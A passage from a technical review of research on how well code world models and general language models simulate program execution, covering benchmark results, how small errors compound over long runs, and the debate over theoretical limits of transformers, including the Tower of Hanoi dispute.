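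The full-size model predicted 58.1% of outputs correctly when it gave the return value directly, and 87.7% when it first wrote out a trace of every step. Reasoning in ordinary English reached 94.3% but used more than twice as many tokens. Before the final stage of training, which rewarded successful reasoning, traces were more accurate than English, at 87.3% versus 83.3%.

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined CWM's remaining errors. Text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. When Rahmani nested five operations on numbers, lists or other non-string data, CWM got all 70 test cases right. With string operations, its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested operations to 25% for five. CWM got these string operations right about 95% of the time when they occurred alone, so if the errors were independent, it should have got about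 79% of the five-operation cases right.

Rahmani attributes this to the way the model divides text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but in the string "a-.-.b" the tokenizer groups the characters differently and that token does not appear. A model asked to split the string at "-." therefore cannot find the separator by looking for its token. This explanation fits the errors, but Rahmani did not test it by retraining the model with a different tokenizer.

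Long sequences of changes to a few variables caused a different problem. Rahmani gave CWM programs in which every line rearranged the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, even though the model wrote down all the values after each line. Most failures began when the model wrote the next line of the program incorrectly. In Rahmani's example, the line it wrote does not appear anywhere in the program. The model updated the variables accurately when Rahmani supplied the correct line each time. It got the final values right in 90% of programs with 128 lines, or about one error in 1,200 steps.

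*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) extends CWM's approach. Programmers rarely step through a whole program, so the model learns to respond to debugger commands. It can enter a function, skip over a call, or jump to a chosen line and predict the variables there. It can also work backwards, suggesting earlier values that would lead to the current ones. A version with 32 billion parameters predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main forward commands. It scored 83.2% on CruxEval outputs, and a version with 1.8 billion parameters scored 57.7%.

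Skipping ahead saves tokens, but the network must compute the effect of all the skipped lines without writing out the intermediate steps. If the skipped part is a long loop, the limits of a single pass apply again.

### Why some runs can be so much longer than others

The trained networks differ greatly in how far they generalise. One likely reason is how much the input to a single step grows as the problem gets larger:

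| Network | What it reads at each step | Largest in training | Largest in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, addition | recent text, including the whole tape | 50 digits | 100 digits, 98% right |
| Hua and colleagues, addition | all the text so far | "short" numbers | "long" numbers, 86.5% right |
| Xu and colleagues | definitions and live state only | 128 steps | 7,552 steps, all right |
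| Papazov and colleagues | one cell and a hidden state of fixed size | 5 symbols | 500 symbols, all right |

The two networks that ran furthest never had to read more at one step than they had in training, while the other two had to find the right place in a longer text. The tasks and networks are too different for a strict comparison.

Even when the input is kept short, small errors add up. To finish a run of 7,552 steps nine times out of ten, a network can average at most about one error per 72,000 steps. This is realistic only if each step is simple and training has covered every kind of step. The rules in Back de Luca and colleagues' training set cover every kind by design, and MicroPy's second sampler is meant to do the same. Python has far more operations and data types, and Rahmani's results with strings show that a model can handle single operations well and still fail when they are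 combined.

CWM's traces also keep every earlier state in the text. In Rahmani's tests on HumanEval, another set of short Python programs, 4.1% of runs reached the 8,000-token limit before finishing, nearly as many as the 4.5% that gave a wrong answer. According to Beck and colleagues, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tried a format in which the model keeps updating a single record of the program's state, and the model predicted more accurately with this format than with the others they compared.

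## How well language models simulate code

Meta trained CWM on execution traces, but most people use general-purpose language models. Without tools, the best of these now correctly predict the output of nearly all short functions. They make far more mistakes when a program takes more steps to run, and some of their correct answers may come from recognising a familiar program instead of working through it.

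### Tests on the models of 2023 and 2024

In 2024 La Malfa and colleagues gave six tests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Code Llama, and AI21's Jurassic-2 Ultra. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Most settings used 90 programs, in three runs of 30, and the prompts asked the models to think step by step. The team published most scores as graphs without exact numbers.

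The simplest test used straight-line programs of 10 to 50 lines that add, subtract and copy five variables. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reliable, GPT-3.5-Turbo was less reliable, and the other three models failed even on short programs. In programs with only one kind of instruction, even the three best models lost accuracy as the length grew to 30 lines. Bitwise "and" and "or" were the hardest instructions for every model, perhaps because they are rare in training data.

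Most errors occurred when a model gave only the final result and no trace. For GPT-4, this was so in more than 95% of cases. Written working could go wrong too. One program starts with a1 = 1 and a3 = 10, and these are the lines that matter to GPT-4's mistake:

`a3 += a3`
`a4 = a3`
`a1 -= a3`
`a3 += a1`
`a3 += a1`

The final value of a4 is 20, because the program copies a3 into a4 just after doubling a3. GPT-4 correctly identified `a4 = a3` as the last line that changes a4, but it kept updating a3 past that line and answered with the later value, 22. It also used 1 for a1 in those later updates, although a1 had changed to −19.

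Another test used programs of 20 or 30 lines in which only a critical path of 5 to 20 lines affects the answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply as the critical path approached the length of the whole program. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 3 can take advantage of a short path. But a model that executes every line would also do better on short paths, because its mistakes on irrelevant lines do not change the answer. If it gets each line right 99% of the time, it will make no mistakes on the critical path in 95% of programs when the path has five lines, but in only 82% when it has twenty.

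In the parallel-loops test, a program has up to nine separate loops, each changing its own variable, and the model reports all the final values. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did equally well regardless of the number of loops. Sometimes only one value in an answer was wrong. In one answer without any working, a model multiplied 1 by −1 ten times and got −1 instead of 1, but gave the other four values correctly. La Malfa and colleagues print another answer as an example of correct simulation, but one of its values also has the wrong sign. The model multiplied 1 by −2 ten times and got −1,024 instead of 1,024.

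Nesting loops adds many steps without making the program much longer. If each loop makes ten passes, three nested loops run the innermost line 1,000 times, and nine run it a billion times. La Malfa and colleagues nested up to nine loops but kept the results between −1,024 and 1,024 so that large numbers would not add to the difficulty. The accuracy of the three best models dropped most beyond two levels of nesting.

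GPT-4 did better than Llama 3 on deeply nested loops and wrote fewer tokens. Llama 3 tried to execute every pass, whereas GPT-4 often worked out the total from the pattern. For example, a loop that adds 2 on each of ten passes adds 20 in total. A human reader would take the same shortcut, but a correct answer reached this way is not evidence that the model can trace a thousand steps.

In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They paired each program, which adds and subtracts variables, with a plain-language version in which people exchange goods. Scores on the two versions mostly rose and fell together, so the difficulty does not come only from Python's notation.

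The extension also gives clearer evidence about critical paths, because it kept the path at five lines while the programs grew from 10 lines to 50. GPT-4o did well on short programs, but its accuracy fell to zero as they got longer. A model that had isolated the five relevant lines would not have been affected by the added ones. GPT-4o's wrong answers often stopped partway through the working, or used an old value of a variable that the program had since reset to zero.

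### Recognising a program instead of following it

La Malfa and colleagues also asked models to simulate eight sorting algorithms on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. Every correct sorting algorithm produces the same list, so a model can get the right answer without reading the code. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have done this on the longest lists. Its answers were accurate but much shorter than those for shorter lists, and gave the sorted list without tracing the algorithm. The researchers call this a "lazy execution regime".

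Two other findings suggest the same conclusion. Accuracy depended only weakly on how many steps an algorithm takes, and it was higher for well-known algorithms such as insertion sort. The evidence about other models is inconsistent. The 2024 paper reports that GPT-4 kept tracing long lists, but the 2025 extension states that the same trends affect GPT-4 and Llama 3.

Models also made the characteristic mistake of dropping copies of a repeated number when sorting a list. One list of 30 numbers contained 58 four times, but the model's sorted version contained it only three times. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model assigned too low a probability to four identical numbers in a row.

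To separate recognition from simulation, La Malfa and colleagues paired five well-known algorithms with slightly altered versions. They removed the functions' usual names and kept the code about as long and as slow as before. One pair consists of the Fibonacci sequence, which adds the last two numbers, and the Padovan sequence, which adds the numbers two and three places back:

| n | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
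|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 34 | 55 |
| Padovan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The programs look alike, but a model that mistakes the second for the first answers 55 instead of 12 for n = 10. The other altered versions sort in descending order, alternately add and subtract the numbers up to n, test whether n + 1 is prime instead of n, and add up only the even numbers in a Collatz sequence. (That sequence halves even numbers and replaces each odd number x with 3x + 1.)

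GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on all the familiar algorithms and much less accurate on the altered ones. Since the alterations barely changed the amount of work, the models must have relied partly on having seen the originals. In 2026, Yeltekin found a related effect in models tuned for programming, which reverted to executing code correctly when asked to trace it as a beginner with a particular misconception would.

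### A prompt that asks for every step

La Malfa and colleagues tried to discourage shortcuts with a prompt they call Chain of Simulation. After the code, it tells the model to simulate the program instruction by instruction, report the trace at the end of each iteration, and think step by step before giving the output. They compared it with an ordinary request to think step by step:

| Task | Effect on GPT-4 | Effect on Llama 3 |
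|---|---|---|
| Straight-line programs and critical paths | better | unchanged or slightly worse |
| Nested loops | worse | slightly better |
| Altered algorithms | usually better | usually better |

The prompt worsened GPT-4's performance on nested loops because it made the model less likely to calculate the total directly. The prompt improved performance on the altered algorithms only slightly, so the models did not reliably follow unfamiliar code even when instructed to.

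One descending sort defeated both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 completely. Its inner loop goes through the list and applies two lines to each pair of neighbours, here called a and b:

`a = max(a, b)`
`b = min(a, b)`

La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a more convoluted way of swapping two elements, but the code does not swap them, because the first line overwrites the smaller number before the second line can use it. The program turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 3, 3], whereas a model that mistakes it for a sorting algorithm would answer [3, 2, 1]. If the correct answers came from an interpreter, as in the other tests, the zero score may be the study's clearest sign that models answer by recognizing a familiar algorithm.

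Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help either, and on long programs it made Llama 3 less accurate because the examples used up its context window. The examples may also have been confusing, since the one La Malfa and colleagues print adds to a variable, a4, that the program never defines.

### Short functions, then and now

CruxEval, the test that Meta used for CWM, dates from January 2024, and its functions have only 3 to 13 lines. *CRUXEval* (2024) reports that the best open models of the time predicted the correct output in 44% of cases and found an input that produced a given output in 47%.

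Scores have since risen as high as 94.3%, which CWM reached with English reasoning, leaving little room for further improvement on the test. Rahmani measured 85.0% for CWM with written traces, and Grok 4 scored about 86% in *The Path Not Taken* (2026).

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) used somewhat harder code. It tested 427 programs from two programming benchmarks on 12 inputs each, including extreme values and inputs that should cause an error. Four reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) scored between 85% and 98%.

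Abdollahi and colleagues then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine types. Some were mistakes in carrying out an instruction, such as getting arithmetic wrong, using the wrong list position, taking the wrong branch or skipping a statement. In other cases, the models misread the input, misjudged what a built-in Python function does, or worked out the right result but reported a different one. Giving the models a calculation tool corrected 58% of the arithmetic errors.

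Predicting every step of a program's execution is much harder than predicting its result. In a test in *CodeAlchemy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the exact execution trace for only 5.6% of programs. A single wrong line counts as failure in such a test, even if it would not have changed the final output.

### How small errors add up

Tests based on simple machines make each step equally explicit. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used tag systems, which work on a queue of symbols, much like the queue machines that Li and Wang simulate with transformers. At each step, the system reads the first symbol, adds the string assigned to that symbol at the back, and deletes the first two symbols. Suppose the rules assign D to both B and E, and EEEDD to C:

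| Step | Symbol read | Added at the back | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | B A E E C |
| 1 | B | D | E E C D |
| 2 | E | D | C D D |
| 3 | C | E E E D D | D E E E D D |

Tag systems can carry out any computation, but each step needs only a lookup and some copying. Wu, Han and colleagues generated 100 tag systems and asked models to write out the queue of symbols after each step, for up to 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94 runs entirely right, Grok 3 got 86, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69, GPT-4.1 26 and o3-mini 7.

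DeepSeek-V3 got 82 runs right, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length, got 45 right. The tests limited answers to 16,384 tokens, which may have put models that reason at length at a disadvantage.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then continued ten of the runs for up to 1,000 steps. The earliest error came at step 16 and the latest at step 683. Wu, Han and colleagues conclude that such models inevitably fail as the number of steps grows, but ten runs of one model cannot establish that.

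*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 on 116 random Turing machines. The machines have 2, 4 or 8 states, start with 8 to 64 symbols on the tape, and halt after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. The models ran with most settings, including those for reasoning, at their defaults.

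In each reply, the model carried out one transition by following a seven-part procedure and then wrote the new tape. A program checked the tape and ended the run at the first mistake. Lima and colleagues ran every machine twice with each model, once showing the model the whole conversation so far and once showing it only the instructions and the current tape, which are enough to determine the next transition.

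Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full history did best, but its accuracy fell below 25% from transition 60 onwards. The introduction to the paper interprets this as getting only about a quarter of transitions right. However, Lima and colleagues define accuracy at transition i as

(runs with at least i correct transitions) / (runs that need at least i transitions)

Since a run ends at its first mistake, this accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. In each version, 44 of the 116 machines need at least 60 transitions, so an accuracy below 25% means that at most 10 of those 44 runs were still correct.

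The accuracy of a single transition is much higher. Suppose each transition is correct with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of 60 correct transitions in a row is then p multiplied by itself 60 times, so

p⁶⁰ = 0.25

p = 0.25^(1/60) ≈ 0.977

Under these assumptions, the model gets about 97.7% of transitions right, or one wrong in every 44. If it got only 25% right, its chance of reaching transition 60 without a mistake would be about 10⁻³⁶.

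Even much better accuracy per step is not enough for long runs. With 99% of transitions correct, the probability of completing a 128-transition run is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

The 97.7% figure is an estimate that depends on the assumptions. Machines with longer tapes were harder, so errors were not equally likely in every run. The same 25% could also arise if the model made no errors on a quarter of the machines and failed early on all the others.

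Keeping the full conversation history improved accuracy overall, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 with the full history ever completed a run of 128 transitions. Lima and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier reasoning helps it with the next transition. The full history also raised the average cost of a Gemini 2.5 Pro run from $0.61 to $1.71.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The calculation above assumes that the error rate stays constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

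Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But Qwen3-32B, which did best when answering directly, still made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the rise did not come just from carrying old mistakes forward. To find the cause of the rise, they replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the hundredth turn wrong. With an error-free history, very large models were still nearly perfect on that turn.

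A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Self-conditioning may also help explain why the full history was useful in Lima and colleagues' experiment. Their runs stopped at the first mistake, so the history a model saw contained only correct transitions.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Models that did not reason did better when their earlier answers were deleted.

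Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, managed no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

If errors are independent and equally likely, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about

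H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% makes that run ten times as long, at 693 steps. GPT-5's 2,176 steps, at an 80% chance of success, correspond to about one mistake in 9,750 steps.

The same formula puts the three tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on one scale:

| Task | Result | Implied accuracy per step | One mistake in about |
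|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers (Sinha and colleagues) | 80% of runs correct at 120 steps | 99.81% | 540 steps |
| Tag systems (Wu, Han and colleagues) | 94% correct at 30 steps | 99.79% | 490 steps |
| Turing machines (Lima and colleagues) | 25% correct at 60 steps | 97.7% | 44 steps |

The first two rates are similar, although the tasks differ. A step in the Turing machine test is much larger, because the model has to follow a seven-part procedure and copy the tape. If each part were equally error-prone, accuracy per part would be about 99.67%, or one mistake in 300, which is closer to the other rates.

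Sums are also unusually easy to compute. The order of the additions does not matter, so a model can add the numbers in separate groups and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn task can in theory be done in parallel this way. GPT-5's result therefore does not show that it could follow 2,176 swaps.

### Recent models without tools

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested code from programming contests, textbook algorithms and a software library in October 2026. Each of its 400 cases asks four questions. Two ask for the program's output on a shorter and a longer run. The others stop the longer run inside a loop or just after it and ask for the values of several variables. These are the percentages of correct answers:

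| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

The first four rows show models with their reasoning mode on. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B did not get a single question about variables right.

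Questions about variables may be harder partly because the model has to get several values right at once. A model that recognises an algorithm may also be able to work out its output by another method, without computing the program's intermediate variables.

The shorter and longer runs use the same code. On the Python programs, the models with reasoning on got the shorter run right and the longer run wrong 339 times, while the reverse happened 26 times. But longer runs also involve different branches, larger numbers and longer outputs, and a statistical analysis that included both run length and memory use found no clear separate effect of either. The test therefore shows that longer runs are harder, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the number of steps.

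Thirty of the cases use the same library routine, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and no other model answered any correctly. High scores on contest programs evidently do not carry over to all real code.

*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate the responses of a software environment in text. In some tasks, the model has to decide whether to approve requests by applying rules it received hundreds of turns earlier. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, failed 20 of 76 long tasks of this kind.

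In one of them, the weight of each vote depends on a stored number, which should be 89. GPT-6 Astra worked out this number and applied the rules correctly. Grok 4.6 used 262 instead and got the wrong answer, although it made no further mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures reliability more generally. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 92.4% and 100% on the paper's measures, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored between 73.7% and 100%.

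### What changes when a model has tools

A model with access to an interpreter can run the program and copy the output, so its score doesn't measure how well it simulates code. Tests that provide only tools for single operations are more informative, because the model still has to choose each operation and pass on the right values.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with MD5, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. A model that uses about 5.5 billion weights at a time completed the calculation with 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results. In a second version, a language model also did the arithmetic, repeating each operation and taking a vote on the result. It completed the calculation again.

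Voting on each operation can make a long simulation much more reliable. If a model gets each operation right 99% of the time, it has only a 14% chance of getting 196 in a row right. If it does each operation three times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, the error rate per operation falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, and the chance of getting all 196 right rises to 94%.

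Voting only on the final answer helps much less, because most complete runs contain a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that voting this way barely changed how many numbers a model could add up.

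## What a theorem can and cannot say about a failure

A wrong answer about a program does not show why the model failed, so researchers often try to explain it with a theorem about transformers or the shape of an accuracy curve. Four arguments of this kind are common, and each depends on a premise that researchers usually leave unstated.

### "A suitable network exists, so training is to blame"

La Malfa and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss the models' trouble with bitwise "and" and "or". They point out that even a simple network can compute these operations, and suggest that the models failed because the operations are rare in training data. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

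1. Some setting of a transformer's weights carries out the task.
2. The model being tested could have had such weights.
3. The model fails at the task.
4. So training missed a solution that was available.

An existence proof describes a network with a certain size, precision, position encoding and input format. A deployed model may differ in any of these, so applying the proof to it requires separate evidence. The memory in Tzamos's construction needs hard attention and about 41 binary digits for a long trace, but many language models run in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Input format matters for the bitwise instructions. To compute 10 & 9, a language model has to convert the decimal numbers to 1010 and 1001, combine them into 1000, and convert that back to 8. A small network that receives the bits directly skips both conversions.

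For short programs the premise is plausible, since large models have more layers and wider vectors than many of the constructions need. The best evidence comes from keeping the network and changing only its training. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that small transformers could not learn to tell whether a graph contains a given connection. They could learn it when training gave feedback on every connection instead of only on the final answer, so the original training caused the failure in this case.

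An existence theorem about transformers asserts only that suitable weights exist, so a trained model's errors are not evidence against it. Lima and colleagues describe their Turing machine experiment as a test of the claim that chain of thought makes transformers Turing-complete. The theorems behind that claim are existence theorems, so errors by four trained models do not count against them.

### "Fixed depth makes success impossible"

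Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, mention two groups, led by Nouha Dziri and Binghui Peng, that have attributed errors in multi-step tasks to a limit on what transformers can express. Applied to code, the argument is that tracking swaps among five variables is NC1-complete and fixed-depth transformers cannot go beyond TC0, so language models must fail at this task.

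The theorem's conclusion follows only if TC0 ≠ NC1, the model answers in a single pass, and the programs can be of any length. A reasoning model simulating a 30-line program takes more than one pass, and the program's length is fixed, so the last two conditions don't hold. Even in one pass, 17 layers can combine 131,072 permutations, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an error by line 30.

Raju and Netrapalli also object that modern models write out their reasoning. In one of their tests, the model runs what is in effect a straight-line program. It starts with a number C and repeatedly replaces it with A × C + B, taking A and B from two lists. Three reasoning models became less accurate as the lists got longer. The single-pass limit cannot explain this because all three could write intermediate steps.

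### An argument about hallucination

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) count operations instead of layers. They estimate that a pass over N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, takes roughly N²d operations, whatever the question. They combine this with a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which implies that some problems solvable in about n³ steps cannot be solved in about n². They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, and that a second model cannot reliably check the answer.

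However, N²d is an estimate for one pass, and every new token brings another pass. One of the paper's examples asks for all strings of length k made from two tokens. The answer contains 2ᵏ strings, so it is exponentially long, but the model also runs exponentially many passes to write it. The limit on output length is what stops the model.

Another example is matrix multiplication, which takes about n³ multiplications by the school method. A prompt that writes out two n × n matrices contains at least 2n² tokens, so

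N²d ≥ (2n²)²d = 4n⁴d

which is more than n³. By Sikka and Sikka's own count, a single pass performs enough operations. It may still be unable to arrange them in the right order with so few layers, but that is a question of depth. Faster methods than the school one also exist, and the 1965 theorem does not identify matrix multiplication as a problem that needs n³ steps.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help. They argue that each step still has the same limited complexity, and that token budgets are too small for many tasks. On the first point, they overlook that a long calculation can consist of simple steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P, which includes every problem with an n³ algorithm. The second point is sound for large enough tasks. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the school method takes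 a million multiplications, and a model that writes each one down may run out of tokens.

Correct answers cannot refute the theorem, because its definition of hallucination also includes those that the model reached by accident, without carrying out the task properly.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves a more general result with a diagonal argument, which defines the true answers so that they differ from the model's. Any language model then makes errors on infinitely many inputs. These errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) calls for care in applying such proofs to practice. The original paper also acknowledges that its theorem does not cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Tracing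 a short program may well be such a problem.

### "Accuracy collapses, so there is no algorithm"

The best-known dispute about this argument began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

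Accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, starting at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise.

That conclusion assumes that a model with a correct method would not show such a collapse. But a model that follows the right method can show one if it makes errors at a constant rate per move. If it has an even chance of reaching move 100 without an error, it will solve 81% of puzzles with five disks, 17% with eight and 0.1% with ten.

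*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) proves that if a task combines n results, each wrong with the same probability and independently of the others, the final answer is almost certain to be wrong once n is large enough. The proof assumes that different intermediate results rarely lead to the same final answer. It does not depend on how the model works, so it would apply equally to a person doing sums by hand.

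Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent error rate did not fit their data well. They assume instead that small errors in attention add up over the text, and that the output goes wrong when the total error passes a threshold. The typical size of the total grows in proportion to the task's length c. In the simplest case, with two independent directions in which the model can err, their formula becomes

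accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. Here are the two curves when both are set to 50% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The second curve stays nearly flat and then drops steeply, which looks like a sudden loss of ability even though the method has not changed.

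Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts. It fitted almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted when the prompt forced the model to add digit by digit. This suggests that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

The good fit shows that a collapse is compatible with a correct method, but it does not prove that the model has one or that attention errors are the cause. A version in which the errors grow with the square root of the length fits about as well, and other mechanisms might produce similar curves.

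### What the Apple dispute settled

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the Tower of Hanoi results reflect limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks, so it cannot explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. This is an error rather than an abbreviation. The 255 moves also take only about 2,550 tokens, which undermines Sikka and Sikka's use of the collapse as evidence that reasoning budgets are too small.

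In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each time from the current position. It still started failing at about eight disks, so output length is not the whole explanation. But the full solution still took the same number of moves, and small errors could still add up.

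Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of tokens causes the collapse. They made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the highest-scoring token, and it failed sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky sampling, but not errors in the scores, which Raju and Netrapalli identify as the problem.

Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already had a working method, since they made many correct moves before the first mistake, but made errors in carrying it out. If so, there was little reason to expect the algorithm to help.

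Raju and Netrapalli varied how many moves of the puzzle the model had to write, while keeping the number of disks at ten. The prompt supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 6 is 110, where the last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and it followed their formula.

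One of Apple's findings does not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate per move were the same, it should have got equally far with both. Extra disks may make each move harder, or the model may change its method with the size of the puzzle.

In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together. Lawsen noticed that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the original study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person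 boat. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. Shojaee and colleagues count the exact execution of steps as part of it, while Sinha and colleagues separate planning from execution. Both descriptions can be true of a model that knows the method but makes a mistake at move 40.

### "A model has done it, so nothing stands in the way"

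Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small trial, they succeeded almost every time using fewer than 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen took this as proof that their reasoning was intact. But an interpreter would produce the solution's 32,767 moves, so the result shows that the models can write the algorithm, but not that they can execute it.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It uses language models for every move. Each call handles one move, and the system collects answers until one leads by k votes. It discards responses that show signs of being unreliable.

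Suppose 99% of votes are correct, all wrong votes agree with one another, and the votes are independent. The probability that the wrong answer wins is then

1/(1 + 99ᵏ)

With k = 3, the chance of an error on each move is about one in 970,000, so the chance of a perfect run of 1,048,575 moves is about 34%. With k = 4, the chance of a perfect run is about 99%.

Such a success refutes the claim that no system built from transformers can carry out a million steps. It does not show that a single pass can do so, because the system divides the work among a million or more calls. Similarly, a long, correct trace shows what a transformer can do with generated tokens, and a model that calls an interpreter shows mainly that it can use one. No finite run can refute a theorem about inputs of unlimited length.

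### How well seven theories predicted trained networks

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with the behaviour of trained networks on 19 tasks, such as parity, binary addition, balanced brackets, k-hop and finding paths in graphs. Each theory predicts whether a task is easy or hard for a transformer that answers in one pass. The researchers proved the predictions that nobody had yet worked out.

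They ran three kinds of experiment:

- **New inputs of the same size.** Four-layer networks trained on up to 65,536 examples, at input sizes from 8 to 256.
- **Longer inputs.** Networks trained on sizes 8 to 32 and faced tests up to size 256. The researchers tried three model sizes and nine position encodings, with five runs of each combination.
- **Pretrained language models.** Five models answered with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128.

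A task counted as easy if at least one network or model passed at the largest size. For most tasks, passing meant scoring at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, so a yes-or-no task where guessing is right half the time required 95% accuracy.

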